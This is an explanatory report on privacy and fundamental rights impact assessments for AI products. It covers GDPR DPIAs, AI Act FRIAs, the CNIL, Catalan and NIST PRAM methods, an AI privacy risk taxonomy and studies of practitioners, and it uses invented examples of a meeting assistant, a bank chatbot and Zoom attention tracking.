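# Privacy impact assessments for new AI products: structured tools, the risks and mitigations they produce, and whether they improve the result

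## What a privacy impact assessment is and what AI adds to it

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a structured written review of how a system could harm people through their personal data and what its makers will do to prevent or reduce those harms. The makers write it before anyone uses the system, while the design is still easy to change. A typical PIA describes what data the system will use and why, lists and rates the privacy risks, and records the mitigations, which are changes to the design, rules or practice that make a risk less likely or less severe.

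A PIA examines a planned system and can end with a decision not to build it. By contrast, privacy audits and legal compliance checks examine systems that already run, as Tancock, Pearson and Charlesworth pointed out in *The Emergence of Privacy Impact Assessments* (2010).

### Where the practice came from

Roger Clarke's *Privacy impact assessment* (2009) defines the PIA as a systematic process for evaluating a project's potential effects on privacy, and traces its spread from the mid-1990s. Clarke found that it descends from technology assessment, which the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment carried out from 1972 to 1995, and from the environmental impact statement, which the United States began to require for major projects in 1970. People living near those projects soon grew cynical about the statements, because a developer could satisfy the law with a document that glossed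 over the damage. Environmental reformers responded with the impact "assessment", a process that includes public consultation and review, and in which the document is only the final product.

Privacy regulators adopted the same idea. In 1977 a US study commission complained that federal privacy law gave no way to ask whether a record-keeping system should "exist at all". Privacy commissioners in Canada, New Zealand and Australia developed the method in the 1990s, and by June 1998 Ontario's government would not approve a large computing project without a completed PIA.

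Clarke harshly criticized US agencies, which wrote of "completing" a PIA and checked their projects against only a narrow set of statutes. He called the Department of Homeland Security's versions "PIAs in name only". He also noted that many official guidelines were checklists, which easily lead to documents that show only a superficial grasp of the problem. This remains a worry, because anything that makes the form easier to fill in may also make it easier to fill in without thinking.

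### What the law requires

Clarke thought it counterproductive to require a PIA for every project, and most laws set a threshold. The best-known threshold is in the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Under Article 35, a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. "Processing" covers anything done with personal data, from collection to deletion. UK law imposes the same duty.

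Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to contain at least a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the measures planned to address those risks. Hurried authors are most tempted to skip the necessity test. According to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, published for consultation, the controller has to show that the processing works and is the least intrusive way of reaching the goal. To judge proportionality, the controller then considers whether the benefits outweigh the harm to people's rights.

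Three kinds of processing always need a DPIA under Article 35(3): extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For everything else the controller has to judge, and EU regulators have published nine criteria to help. PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, lists them:

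- evaluating or scoring people
- making automated decisions that affect people legally or in a similarly serious way
- monitoring people systematically
- using sensitive or very personal information
- working with data on a large scale
- combining or matching separate datasets
- using information about vulnerable people
- using technology in an innovative way
- keeping people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

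The regulators' rule of thumb is that processing needs a DPIA in most cases if it meets two of the nine criteria. Most AI products that handle personal data will meet the criterion on innovative technology, so meeting one more is usually enough to call for a DPIA.

If the assessment shows that the risk stays high after mitigation, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection regulator before starting the processing. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six, and it can forbid the processing. Because the controller rates the remaining risk itself, an organisation in a hurry has a reason to rate it "medium". The EU AI Act separately requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

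In the United States, section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to conduct a PIA before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable personal information, and before they start certain new electronic collections of such information from ten or more people. A senior official reviews the PIA, and the agency publishes it where practicable. Section 208 does not apply to private companies' own products.

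The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that the state's new rules would take effect on 1 January 2026. A business covered by the state's consumer privacy act must complete a risk assessment before it begins any of six activities, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs or healthcare (CPPA, 2026). The rules also cover training, so a company that plans to extract faceprints from people's photographs to train a face recognition system must assess that plan, whether or not it has a product to sell.

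The California rules are unusually strict about vagueness. A business may not give its purpose as "to improve our services". It must state the minimum data the purpose needs, say whether it will go ahead, and name the people who approved the assessment, at least one of whom must have a part in the decision to proceed. Businesses must assess processing that began before the rules took effect by 31 December 2027, and must update an assessment within 45 days of a material change in the processing. By 1 April 2028 they must send the agency information about their 2026 and 2027 assessments, mostly counts and categories, with an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. The agency or the state's Attorney General can demand the full reports, which a business must then hand over within 30 days. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), advises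 companies to build a standard template and an intake questionnaire.

### Likelihood, severity and residual risk

The core of any PIA is the rating of risks. As an invented example, a company plans an office assistant that records meetings and summarizes them with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes and answers in ordinary language. The company should write a DPIA because the assistant would use new technology to monitor workers, whom the EDPB counts among people in a position of dependency or vulnerability.

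The usual formula for scoring a risk multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated on a scale of two to five levels. Suppose the team uses four levels and identifies the risk that an employee mentions an illness in a meeting and the summary goes out to the whole department. The team rates both likelihood and severity at 3, which gives 9 out of a possible 16. It then decides to send summaries only to people who attended, and to let each of them remove passages before they go out. The likelihood drops to 1, but the severity stays at 3 because the disclosure would do just as much harm if it happened. The new score of 3 is the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation. Other mitigations reduce severity. For example, if the company deletes recordings after a week, a leak exposes one week of meetings rather than three years.

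Multiplying likelihood by severity can mislead. A second risk might be that a recording of someone reporting harassment reaches the manager they accused. At likelihood 1 and severity 4 it scores 4, less than half of the first risk's original 9. Yet the EDPB considers that a controller may have to treat a risk as unacceptable when the harm would be very severe, however unlikely it is. The scores are also judgements on a scale whose steps may not be equal, and two competent assessors could easily give different ones.

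### Where AI strains the form

The EDPB also asks controllers to treat harms that arise when something breaks separately from harms that arise when everything works as designed. Older privacy practice developed largely around leaks and misuse, but many of the problems with AI products come from normal operation.

A PIA usually opens with a list of the data a system collects, but an AI model can also produce sensitive information that nobody collected. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes the case of a model that Argentina's government deployed in 2018 to predict teenage pregnancy in low-income areas from first name, last name and address. A list of inputs alone would have shown three ordinary items and missed the pregnancy prediction. Similarly, a model might use the meeting assistant's recordings to guess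 who is depressed or about to resign.

Training a model complicates the part of the form on purposes and retention. Companies are tempted to use data collected for one product to train the next model. The dating site OkCupid contacted an AI startup, Clarifai, which used images from the site to build a service that estimates the age, sex and race of faces. A trained model may also reproduce its training data. Lee Luda, a chatbot trained on real conversations, disclosed users' names, nicknames and home addresses. Deleting recordings after a week therefore protects people much less if the company has already trained a model on them.

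Errors about people are easier to overlook because they do not look like a breach of secrecy. The meeting assistant could write a fluent summary that attributes an angry remark to the wrong colleague, and no one outside the meeting would know. Some products rely on inferences that are doubtful from the start. For example, insurers and lenders have used DeepScore, which analyses voices for signs of deception, to pick low-risk clients.

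AI products can also be used in ways nobody planned. People can use a general-purpose system for anything they can get it to do, so even an honest description of its purposes will be incomplete. Users of Prime Voice AI, a text-to-speech tool, made imitation celebrity voices say racist things. A manager with access to the meeting assistant could ask it who complained most last quarter. The gap between described and actual uses is widest for a product concept, a description of a product's purpose, data and uses written before the product exists, because there are no users to observe yet.

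### The AI privacy taxonomy

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, studied which privacy risks AI changes. They started from a public database of AI incidents documented by journalists and other contributors, which held 1,049 cases as of August 2023. Of these, 364 had a privacy label. Two researchers read the sources for all 364 and dropped the cases that involved no AI or no privacy risk to users, which left 310. They also checked a random 69 of the 685 unlabelled cases, found privacy risks in 11, and added those, for a total of 321.

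They sorted the incidents using a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, before modern AI, and revised the categories as they went. For each incident they asked whether AI had created the risk (made it possible in that form), worsened it (increased its scale, frequency or intensity) or left it much as it was. Two coders independently labelled 65 of the incidents and agreed closely. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94. AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (92.8%).

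The AI privacy taxonomy, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2024, lists twelve kinds of risk. One incident can fall under several of them.

| Risk | What it means | How AI creates or worsens it | Incidents (of 321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording people's activities | Models reward mass collection: South Korea's justice ministry tried to build a traveller-screening system on photos of over 100 million foreigners | 150 |
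| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | Face recognition works at scale, in near real time and even on people wearing masks | 124 |
| Aggregation | Combining data about a person to infer what the data do not state | A startup scored babysitters for risks such as drug abuse from thousands of social media posts | 49 |
| Phrenology/physiognomy | Inferring character, emotion or preferences from the face, body or voice | Researchers trained models to guess sexual orientation from photos | 27 |
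| Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent | Critics accused Amazon and Microsoft of improving their face recognition with a dataset meant for non-commercial research | 39 |
| Exclusion | Failing to give people notice of, or control over, the use of their data | A patient found her private medical photos referenced in LAION-5B, a huge public training dataset | 149 |
| Insecurity | Carelessness in protecting data from leaks and improper access | Gig workers hired to label images from iRobot's household robots leaked some of them online | 17 |
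| Exposure | Revealing intimate matters that people learn to conceal | Image tools "undress" people or put their faces into pornographic videos | 17 |
| Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about people | Generators produce fake voices and images that people struggle to recognise as fake | 20 |
| Disclosure | Revealing or improperly sharing personal data | Britain's health service shared records of 1.6 million patients with Google to develop a kidney-injury model | 45 |
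| Increased accessibility | Making potentially sensitive data easier for more people to reach | Researchers published a dataset on almost 70,000 OkCupid users, including sexual preferences and drug use | 23 |
| Intrusion | Disturbing a person's solitude in physical space | Everyday devices join a monitoring network: Ring doorbells also capture the neighbours | 160 |

Phrenology/physiognomy is the only entry with no counterpart in Solove's list. It covers unfounded inferences from traits that people cannot change, and is named after the discredited sciences of reading character from the skull and face.

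The taxonomy is based on real incidents, so it is a good source of prompts for someone writing a PIA, but it is a poor guide to how common each risk is. The random check implies that the database contains roughly a hundred more privacy cases that were not labelled, and press coverage favours cameras over quieter harms. In about half of the exclusion cases (76 of 149), AI had not really changed the risk. The taxonomy also covers errors poorly. Lee and colleagues set aside incidents they judged to concern inaccuracy rather than privacy, and their distortion category is mostly about people making fakes, so the misattributed remark in the meeting summary does not clearly fit any category. The database snapshot dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, too early to include much about AI agents that read a person's mail and act on it.

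The taxonomy also shows that the standard technical fixes cover few of the risks. Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that no single person's record stands out, and federated learning trains a model without gathering the raw data in one place. Both help prevent leaks of training data but do nothing about deepfakes.

### What practitioners knew and did

Some of the same researchers had also asked how much of this reaches the people who build the products. In *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners, mostly engineers, designers, researchers and product managers, at 25 companies. Each chose a consumer AI product on which they or their team had done privacy work, and explained what privacy meant for it, what motivated or hindered their work on it, and which tools they used. The interviewers deliberately avoided suggesting any AI-specific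 risks.

The practitioners' answers covered five of the twelve kinds. Fourteen people mentioned insecurity, ten identification, four exclusion, three surveillance and two secondary use. This order is nearly the reverse of the one in the incident counts. Insecurity ties for the rarest kind in the taxonomy, and in 12 of its 17 cases AI made no real difference. Surveillance appears in nearly half the incidents, but only three practitioners mentioned it. The comparison is rough because the two counts measure different things, but it suggests that people who think of privacy as data security will focus their assessments on it.

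Regulation was the main motive for privacy work, and 19 of the 35 participants mentioned it. It also limited that work. Six described colleagues or routines that stopped at compliance, and a lead designer who pushed for more joked about being "the buzzkill". Nineteen complained about the extra engineering work. Others said that privacy work slowed promotion or was the legal team's responsibility.

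The practitioners had mostly generic support. Eighteen had taken company privacy training, which one engineer summed up as "nothing but a general concept". Eleven could consult privacy or legal experts, but only if they knew what to ask. Three mentioned checklists or review forms. Without better guidance, some improvised. A data scientist on a recommendation system said that privacy seldom came up because the work mostly derived from an established product. Lee and colleagues warned that a derivative product can put old data to a new use without consent. Practitioners asked for guidance specific to AI and to their own product, which tools such as *Privy* (2025) try to provide.

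The sample probably makes the industry look more aware of privacy risks than it is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already taken part in discussions about privacy. But practitioners who did not mention deepfakes unprompted may still know what they are. Lack of awareness is also only part of the problem. *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) found that AI developers in Europe knew of proposed mitigations for privacy risks but reported that hardly anyone used them. A tool that teaches practitioners to name more risks could therefore improve the assessment document without changing the product.

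## Official forms and software from European authorities

In Europe, people writing a PIA can start from a regulator's free form. Each form turns the law's general duties into a fixed series of questions, so a company can at least see which ones it has not answered. The test case for all the forms is an invented product, a customer-service chatbot that a bank plans to build with an LLM to answer questions about accounts. When a customer asks about a loan, the chatbot also estimates whether they would qualify.

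### CNIL's method and software

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, based its privacy impact assessment method on a risk technique from France's cybersecurity agency. CNIL's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2015) treats some duties as "non-negotiable" however small the risk, such as having a legitimate purpose and telling people what it is. It calls for protection against risks to people in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. The assessor describes the context, lists the controls (CNIL's word for mitigations), rates the risks and decides whether the result is acceptable. If it is not, the assessor repeats the process.

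CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018) spreads these steps over 25 pages, mostly tables. The bank would first describe the processing and its purposes, who receives each type of data and how long it is kept. In the section on legal principles, it would then justify every purpose, data type and storage period, and explain how customers can see, correct and erase their data. It would mark each answer "acceptable" or "can be improved on" and add a correction where needed. The legal section has no severity or likelihood ratings.

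Those appear only in the security part. After a long list of protections, from encryption to fire prevention, the assessor reaches a risk table with three rows already filled in: illegitimate access to data, unwanted change of data, and disappearance of data. For each, the assessor names the likely sources, threats, impacts and controls, then rates severity and likelihood as negligible, limited, significant or maximum.

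CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) helps with the rating by giving examples of each level. If a criminal obtained the bank's chat transcripts and used them to defraud customers, the severity would be "significant", the level that includes financial loss from phishing. The assessor can then raise or lower the level, for example because many recipients hold the data. The likelihood examples all concern stolen paper, so someone assessing a chatbot has to work out the equivalent. They range from negligible, for theft from a room behind a badge reader and an access code, to maximum, for theft from a public lobby.

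CNIL's first rating already takes account of existing and planned controls, so a reader cannot see how bad the risk would be without them. If the assessor finds the risk unacceptable, they add controls and rate the residual risk. They then plot the three risks on a four-by-four map and record each extra control in an action plan with its manager, cost and progress. To find suitable controls, the assessor can consult a catalogue of measures under about forty headings.

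The free software that CNIL released in late 2017 leads the user through the same steps and shows relevant extracts from the knowledge base. Organisations have been able to add their own material since version 3.0 (June 2021). According to CNIL's *The open source PIA software helps to carry out data protection impact* (2017), users must fill in every field in a section before submitting it for evaluation, and must enter at least one measure for each risk. These rules prevent blank answers, but a user can satisfy the second by typing "encryption", whether or not encryption would help.

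The risk table's three fixed rows are the larger problem for AI products. Suppose the bank's chatbot misreads customers who write imperfect Spanish and tells them not to bother applying for a loan. This harm has no natural place in the table, because nobody has stolen, altered or lost any data. The assessor could mention it under data quality, but that part of the form has no ratings.

CNIL has since filled some of the gap with *Carrying out a data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024). It lists risks to consider when developing AI, including discrimination, invented content about real people, staff who defer too readily to a system's output, and attackers extracting personal data from a model. It suggests measures such as synthetic data, machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) and testing the system by attacking it. CNIL also defines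 "innovative" technology more narrowly than the rule of thumb might suggest. It includes newer AI techniques whose risks are still poorly understood, but not those that have been validated and used in real conditions for years. It still expects a DPIA in most cases for general-purpose models that involve personal data, because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

CNIL also gives product teams a small role in its method. Under its table of roles, the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on privacy law, or the head of information security is responsible for most steps. The project owner mainly supplies information and is responsible only for the action plan. A practitioner who fills in the form alone therefore does work that CNIL expected specialists to lead.

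### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers harms like the mistaken loan estimate more directly. It requires a FRIA, which examines how a high-risk AI system could affect any fundamental right, including equality and access to social benefits as well as privacy. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must carry it out, not the developers. According to *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that deliver public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance risk, with an exception for fraud detection. An ordinary customer-service chatbot needs no FRIA, but the bank's chatbot probably does because it evaluates people's creditworthiness.

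The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system may affect, and what harm it could do them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Under Article 27, a deployer can build on a DPIA that already covers some of these points.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Law | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 |
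| Who must do it | The controller | Certain deployers of high-risk AI |
| What triggers it | Personal data processing that is likely to put people at high risk | First use of the high-risk system, with or without personal data |
| What the regulator receives | A consultation request, if the residual risk is high | The results, with some exceptions |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

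The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the start of the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older guides still give the earlier date. The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, and a draft is out for comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

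The two assessments overlap, so an organisation may want to do them together. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) compares the information that each one needs, so that software could carry answers from one to the other. But the second assessment may then miss what the first one missed, as Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, argues in a note for the European Commission. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), he accepts that a DPIA should legally cover more than data protection, but finds that in practice assessors pay little attention to other rights. When they do consider them, they justify the decision in data protection terms. A bank that starts from its DPIA might record the bad loan estimate as "inaccurate data" and never ask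 which applicants keep getting inaccurate estimates.

### The Catalan template and tool

APDCAT (2025), Catalonia's data protection authority, promotes a model that combines the two assessments. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, written by a Catalan community of data protection officers, is 64 pages long. It opens with six yes-or-no questions:

- Does the project use personal data?
- Will the organisation use the data for another purpose?
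- Does the processing incorporate AI?
- Does the project involve practices that the AI Act prohibits?
- Could the AI affect anyone's fundamental rights?
- Could less intrusive methods achieve the same results?

The assessor also ticks a phase, from research and proof of concept to deployment, so a team can use the template while a product is still a concept. For the bank, the last question matters most, because an ordinary loan calculator might do the job without interpreting anyone's conversation. If the honest answer is "yes", the team could drop the feature before rating any risks.

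The assessor then describes the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, and checks whether the law requires a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The DPIA part covers necessity, people's rights and security. It has a separate heading for the lawfulness of training AI on the data, which matters if the bank wants to reuse its chat logs for training. Unlike CNIL's form, it records an initial security risk, then the controls, then the residual risk. Security takes up 18 pages, and the whole FRIA part takes up five.

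In the FRIA part, the assessor rates four factors for each affected right. Probability and exposure (how many people the harm could reach) combine into likelihood. Gravity and the effort people would need to overcome the harm combine into severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall impact. At each stage, the assessor reads the result from a matrix with one rating along each side. The levels are low, medium, high and very high.

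The bank's team might assess the loan problem as a risk to the right to non-discrimination. In the first tests, the chatbot often underestimates how much customers who write imperfect Spanish could borrow. The team responds with two mitigations. Instead of telling customers that they are unlikely to qualify, the chatbot must now pass them to an adviser. The bank also checks a sample of conversations every month and contacts people who received a wrong answer.

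| Factor | Before the mitigations | After the mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: the error was common in tests | Medium: some customers give up while waiting for an adviser |
| Exposure | High: many customers write in a second language | Medium: only those who leave early remain exposed |
| Gravity | High: a family may miss the chance to buy a home | Medium: most customers face a delay instead of a refusal |
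| Effort to overcome the harm | High: people who never apply do not learn of the mistake | Medium: the bank finds many of the mistakes itself |

Two "high" ratings give a high likelihood and the other two give a high severity, so the initial risk is high. After the mitigations, all four factors and the residual risk are medium. However, every entry is a judgement by the team that wants to launch the chatbot. The second column would be much more convincing if the bank tested the chatbot again with the same customers, but a team could fill it in without testing anything.

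*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that APDCAT released on 7 October 2026 for Windows, macOS and Linux. The program covers only the FRIA. The user enters the system's name, owner and AI models, answers six questions about it, and selects the rights it affects. The user then rates the four factors for each right and adds mitigations, and the program recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. It runs entirely on the user's computer, so a company can describe an unreleased product without uploading the details. APDCAT warns that the results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters.

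### The Commission's method and the refusal to average

The European Commission's research directorate adopted a very similar method, described in a note by Mantelero, who led the group that wrote the Catalan model. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises researchers who apply for EU funding. The note is dated May 2026, and its legal notice states that it is not official EU guidance. Applicants plan and scope the assessment, identify the risks, and then analyse and manage them. They rate each affected right from low to very high, on the same four factors as in the Catalan form, before considering mitigations. The checklist for ethics reviewers includes asking for an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

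Mantelero told APDCAT in an interview that the Catalan scale has four levels because people would put most risks in the middle of a scale with three or five. The levels are words because Mantelero thinks descriptions suit fundamental rights better than mathematics. An assessor can still default to "medium", but that level is in the lower half of the scale.

The Commission's method does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, so the bank has to deal with any right rated "high". Before the mitigations, the chatbot's risk to non-discrimination is high. Suppose its risk to privacy is low because the bank deletes transcripts after a day. On a scale from 1 to 4, the two rights would score 3 and 1, and the average would be 2, or "medium". The bank could lower the average to 1.4 by listing three more rights that the chatbot hardly touches, each scored 1, although nothing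 would have improved for the customers whom the chatbot turned away. Good privacy does not make up for discrimination against them, and many of the people who benefit from the privacy are not the ones who lose the loan.

Rating each right separately makes some decisions harder. If one design carries a high risk to equality and a low risk to privacy, and another carries medium risks to both, the method gives no total for ranking them. The team has to argue for its choice, and a reviewer can disagree with the argument, which is better than hiding the trade-off in a total. But a similar problem remains within the rating for each right. Because exposure counts towards likelihood, a harm that would ruin a few people can be rated lower than one that would ruin thousands. Assessors therefore still need to consider the EDPB's point that some harms may be unacceptable however unlikely they are.

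### Asking the people affected

The GDPR tells controllers to seek, "where appropriate", the views of the people whose data they use. CNIL's form has a sentence to complete, stating that those people "[were/were not] consulted", and a space for the controller to justify its decision. The Catalan template has a short heading for their opinions. For the FRIA, the AI Act encourages deployers in the public sector to consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, according to *Unlocking Ethical AI* by the law firm Timelex.

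*Lean Privacy Review* (2021) describes a cheap substitute for consultation. The method breaks a proposed use of data into smaller parts, generates questionnaires about them, and sends these to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. It then summarizes their concerns for the product team. The paper tested the method on 12 real data practices with 240 crowd workers and compared the results with the concerns of 24 data practitioners.

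New concerns largely stopped appearing after 14 respondents. This took about five and a half hours and cost about $80 for a total of 3.7 hours of work. For every 100 concerns that practitioners identified, the crowd workers raised 89 of them, plus 139 others that practitioners had missed. An estimated 6% of the method's findings were false alarms.

The study is good evidence that practitioners overlook much of what bothers ordinary people, and that a team can find out in a day. It is weaker evidence about risk, because people can only worry about things they understand, and a respondent may not realise that a chatbot could treat second-language writers differently. Crowd workers are also stand-ins for the people a product affects, so the bank would need to recruit people who write Spanish as a second language to learn much about its loan problem. The study counted concerns, so it doesn't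 show whether teams changed their products after reading them.

### Whether the forms improve assessments

There seems to be no published test comparing assessments written with any of these official forms to assessments written without them. The Catalan model has had the most practical testing. Its developers applied it to four real cases, in education, social benefits, hiring and biomedical research. One came from CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, and another concerned a system that detects cancer. The trials mainly show that people can complete the form with expert help. They had no comparison group, and the people who designed the method also judged the result. In an interview, Mantelero called the trials a success but acknowledged that the outcome will always depend on the skill of the expert who applies the model.

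The model has been adopted faster than it has been evaluated. APDCAT (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among its users. This suggests regulators find it workable, though they may have adopted it only because they needed a form before the law took effect.

The evidence that people need help is better. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in high-risk AI and found that many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights was low. A form that lists the rights could plausibly help them notice one they would have missed. But Clarke's worry about superficial answers still applies. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human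 Rights, warns against treating the FRIA as a simple checklist.

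## NIST's worksheets and a tool that turns them into multiple-choice questions

The Catalan template and the European Commission's method rate risks in words and never add them up. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology (PRAM), in which an analyst gives every risk a number so that the organisation can rank its problems and deal with the worst ones first. NIST added PRAM to its privacy resources in January 2020 (NIST, 2020). According to NIST's *Risk Assessment Tools*, PRAM can help an organisation's privacy, cybersecurity, business and IT staff work together.

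### The four worksheets

On the first worksheet, the analyst writes down what the organisation wants from the system, which privacy laws apply, which privacy features the organisation plans to advertise, and how much privacy risk it will tolerate.

The second worksheet covers the design. The analyst maps how data moves through the system, then fills in a table with a row for each "data action", meaning anything the system does with personal data: collecting it, transforming it, keeping it, passing it on or deleting it. Each row lists the data involved, the context and any issues the analyst notices. The map can be useful even without the later steps. Balsa (2023), in *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance*, reports that in one of NIST's pilot projects a chief executive denied that the company used a certain type of data, and the engineers pointed to the map and said that it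 did.

The analyst does the scoring on the third worksheet and chooses mitigations on the fourth. NIST also supplies a catalogue of data actions, such as surveillance and re-identification, that can cause problems for people. The problems it lists are loss of dignity, discrimination, economic loss, loss of self-determination (which includes autonomy and liberty) and loss of trust.

PRAM uses the usual formula, with impact in place of severity: risk = likelihood × impact. Likelihood, from 1 to 10, is the chance that a data action will cause a particular problem for typical people whose data the system uses. For impact, the analyst usually estimates four kinds of cost to the organisation, scores each from 1 to 10, and adds the scores. The four are noncompliance costs such as fines and lawsuits, lost business, damage to reputation, and harm to internal culture. The analyst then adds the risk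 scores of all the problems that belong to the same data action.

The video-conferencing service Zoom once had a feature called attendee attention tracking, which checked whether Zoom was the active program on each attendee's computer. It put a clock icon next to people who seemed inattentive and, after the meeting, produced a report with a percentage for each person. Suppose an analyst assesses one of the feature's data actions, the sharing of each attendee's percentage with the host. The scores in this example are invented.

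| Problem | Likelihood | Noncompliance | Lost business | Reputation | Internal culture | Impact (sum of the four costs) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy: attendees are afraid to open another window | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 144 |
| Loss of dignity: a manager scolds someone who was taking notes in another program | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 75 |
| Loss of trust: attendees stop believing that Zoom respects them | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 120 |

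The data action scores 144 + 75 + 120 = 339. If storing the percentages for 30 days scores only 68, the team should deal with the host's report first. On the fourth worksheet, the team might decide to give the host only one average for the whole meeting. The three likelihoods might then drop to 3, 1 and 3 while the impacts stay the same, giving a residual risk of 54 + 15 + 60 = 129.

### Problems with the arithmetic

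The impact scores in the example measure costs to Zoom, although the harm falls on the attendees. NIST allows this because an organisation may find it hard to estimate the harm to individuals directly. Balsa acknowledges that organisations are also more likely to act on a privacy problem that costs them money. But the people whose attention Zoom tracked were often not the ones who paid for Zoom. If employers liked the feature, the analyst could lower all three "lost business" scores to 1, and the total would fall from 339 to 261 without any change for the attendees. Balsa adds that a company could reduce its reputational costs by spending on public relations instead of privacy.

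Balsa also objects to adding the ratings. There is no evidence that a loss of trust rated 7 and a loss of autonomy rated 5 combine into a harm of 12, or that a 5 for dignity is as bad as a 5 for liberty. Summing also makes a product look safer when the assessment is careless. An analyst who doesn't think of the manager scolding the note-taker gets a total of 264 instead of 339.

Scoring each data action separately can hide risks that come from combining them. Balsa cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that date of birth, gender and postal code together identify up to 87% of people, although each alone identifies almost nobody. Likewise, one clock icon in one meeting means little, but a year of reports could show a manager which employees have lost interest in their jobs. PRAM's focus on "typical" individuals can also leave out the people harmed most. For example, an attendee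 who needs another program open because of a disability would look inattentive in every meeting.

PRAM does not specify how much risk is too much, or how to weigh risks against benefits. By contrast, a team that applied the GDPR's necessity test might well conclude that attention tracking is unnecessary. Balsa concludes that an organisation with no real interest in privacy could use this freedom to produce an assessment that justifies what it already wanted to do. However, Balsa analyses only the method itself, not how well it works for people who want to do a good job.

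### Twelve beginners try PRAM

Li, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAkinator*, watched 12 beginners use the worksheets. The researchers, at two campuses of the University of California, recruited nine undergraduates, two graduate students and one software engineer, all aged 22 to 24. On average, the participants rated their knowledge of privacy principles at 1.58 out of 5. After a short training session, each chose one of four real products to assess as if they were its developer:

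- Zoom's attention tracking
- Amazon's Alexa voice assistant
- the retailer Target's system for predicting which customers were pregnant
- 23andMe's genetic tests

They had two hours, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Li and colleagues chose PRAM partly because they considered it lighter than LINDDUN, another method for finding privacy threats.

The participants struggled most with the second worksheet, which covers the design. Many lost focus. One person assessing Zoom spent ten minutes on data collection, rushed through everything else and missed disclosure to third parties. The software engineer described Alexa's storage in detail but overlooked how often the device listens for its wake word, which largely determines how much it monitors a household.

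Some omissions came from ignorance and others from forgetting. The participant who rushed through the Zoom assessment had not thought about deleting the data or limiting who could see it, but recognised at once that both mattered when the researchers raised them. He also knew that attendees should get a notification, but forgot to include it. Others had thought of consent earlier and then left it out because the worksheet had no prompt for it. A tool can help users who forget just by asking a question, but users who don't know about an issue also have to understand why the question matters.

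The worksheet's wording also confused participants, who couldn't tell "transformation" from "transfer" and didn't know whether to describe the system in general terms or down to its algorithms. The worksheet explained "contextual factors" inconsistently, in one place with examples such as how often the system collects data and in another as people's perceptions.

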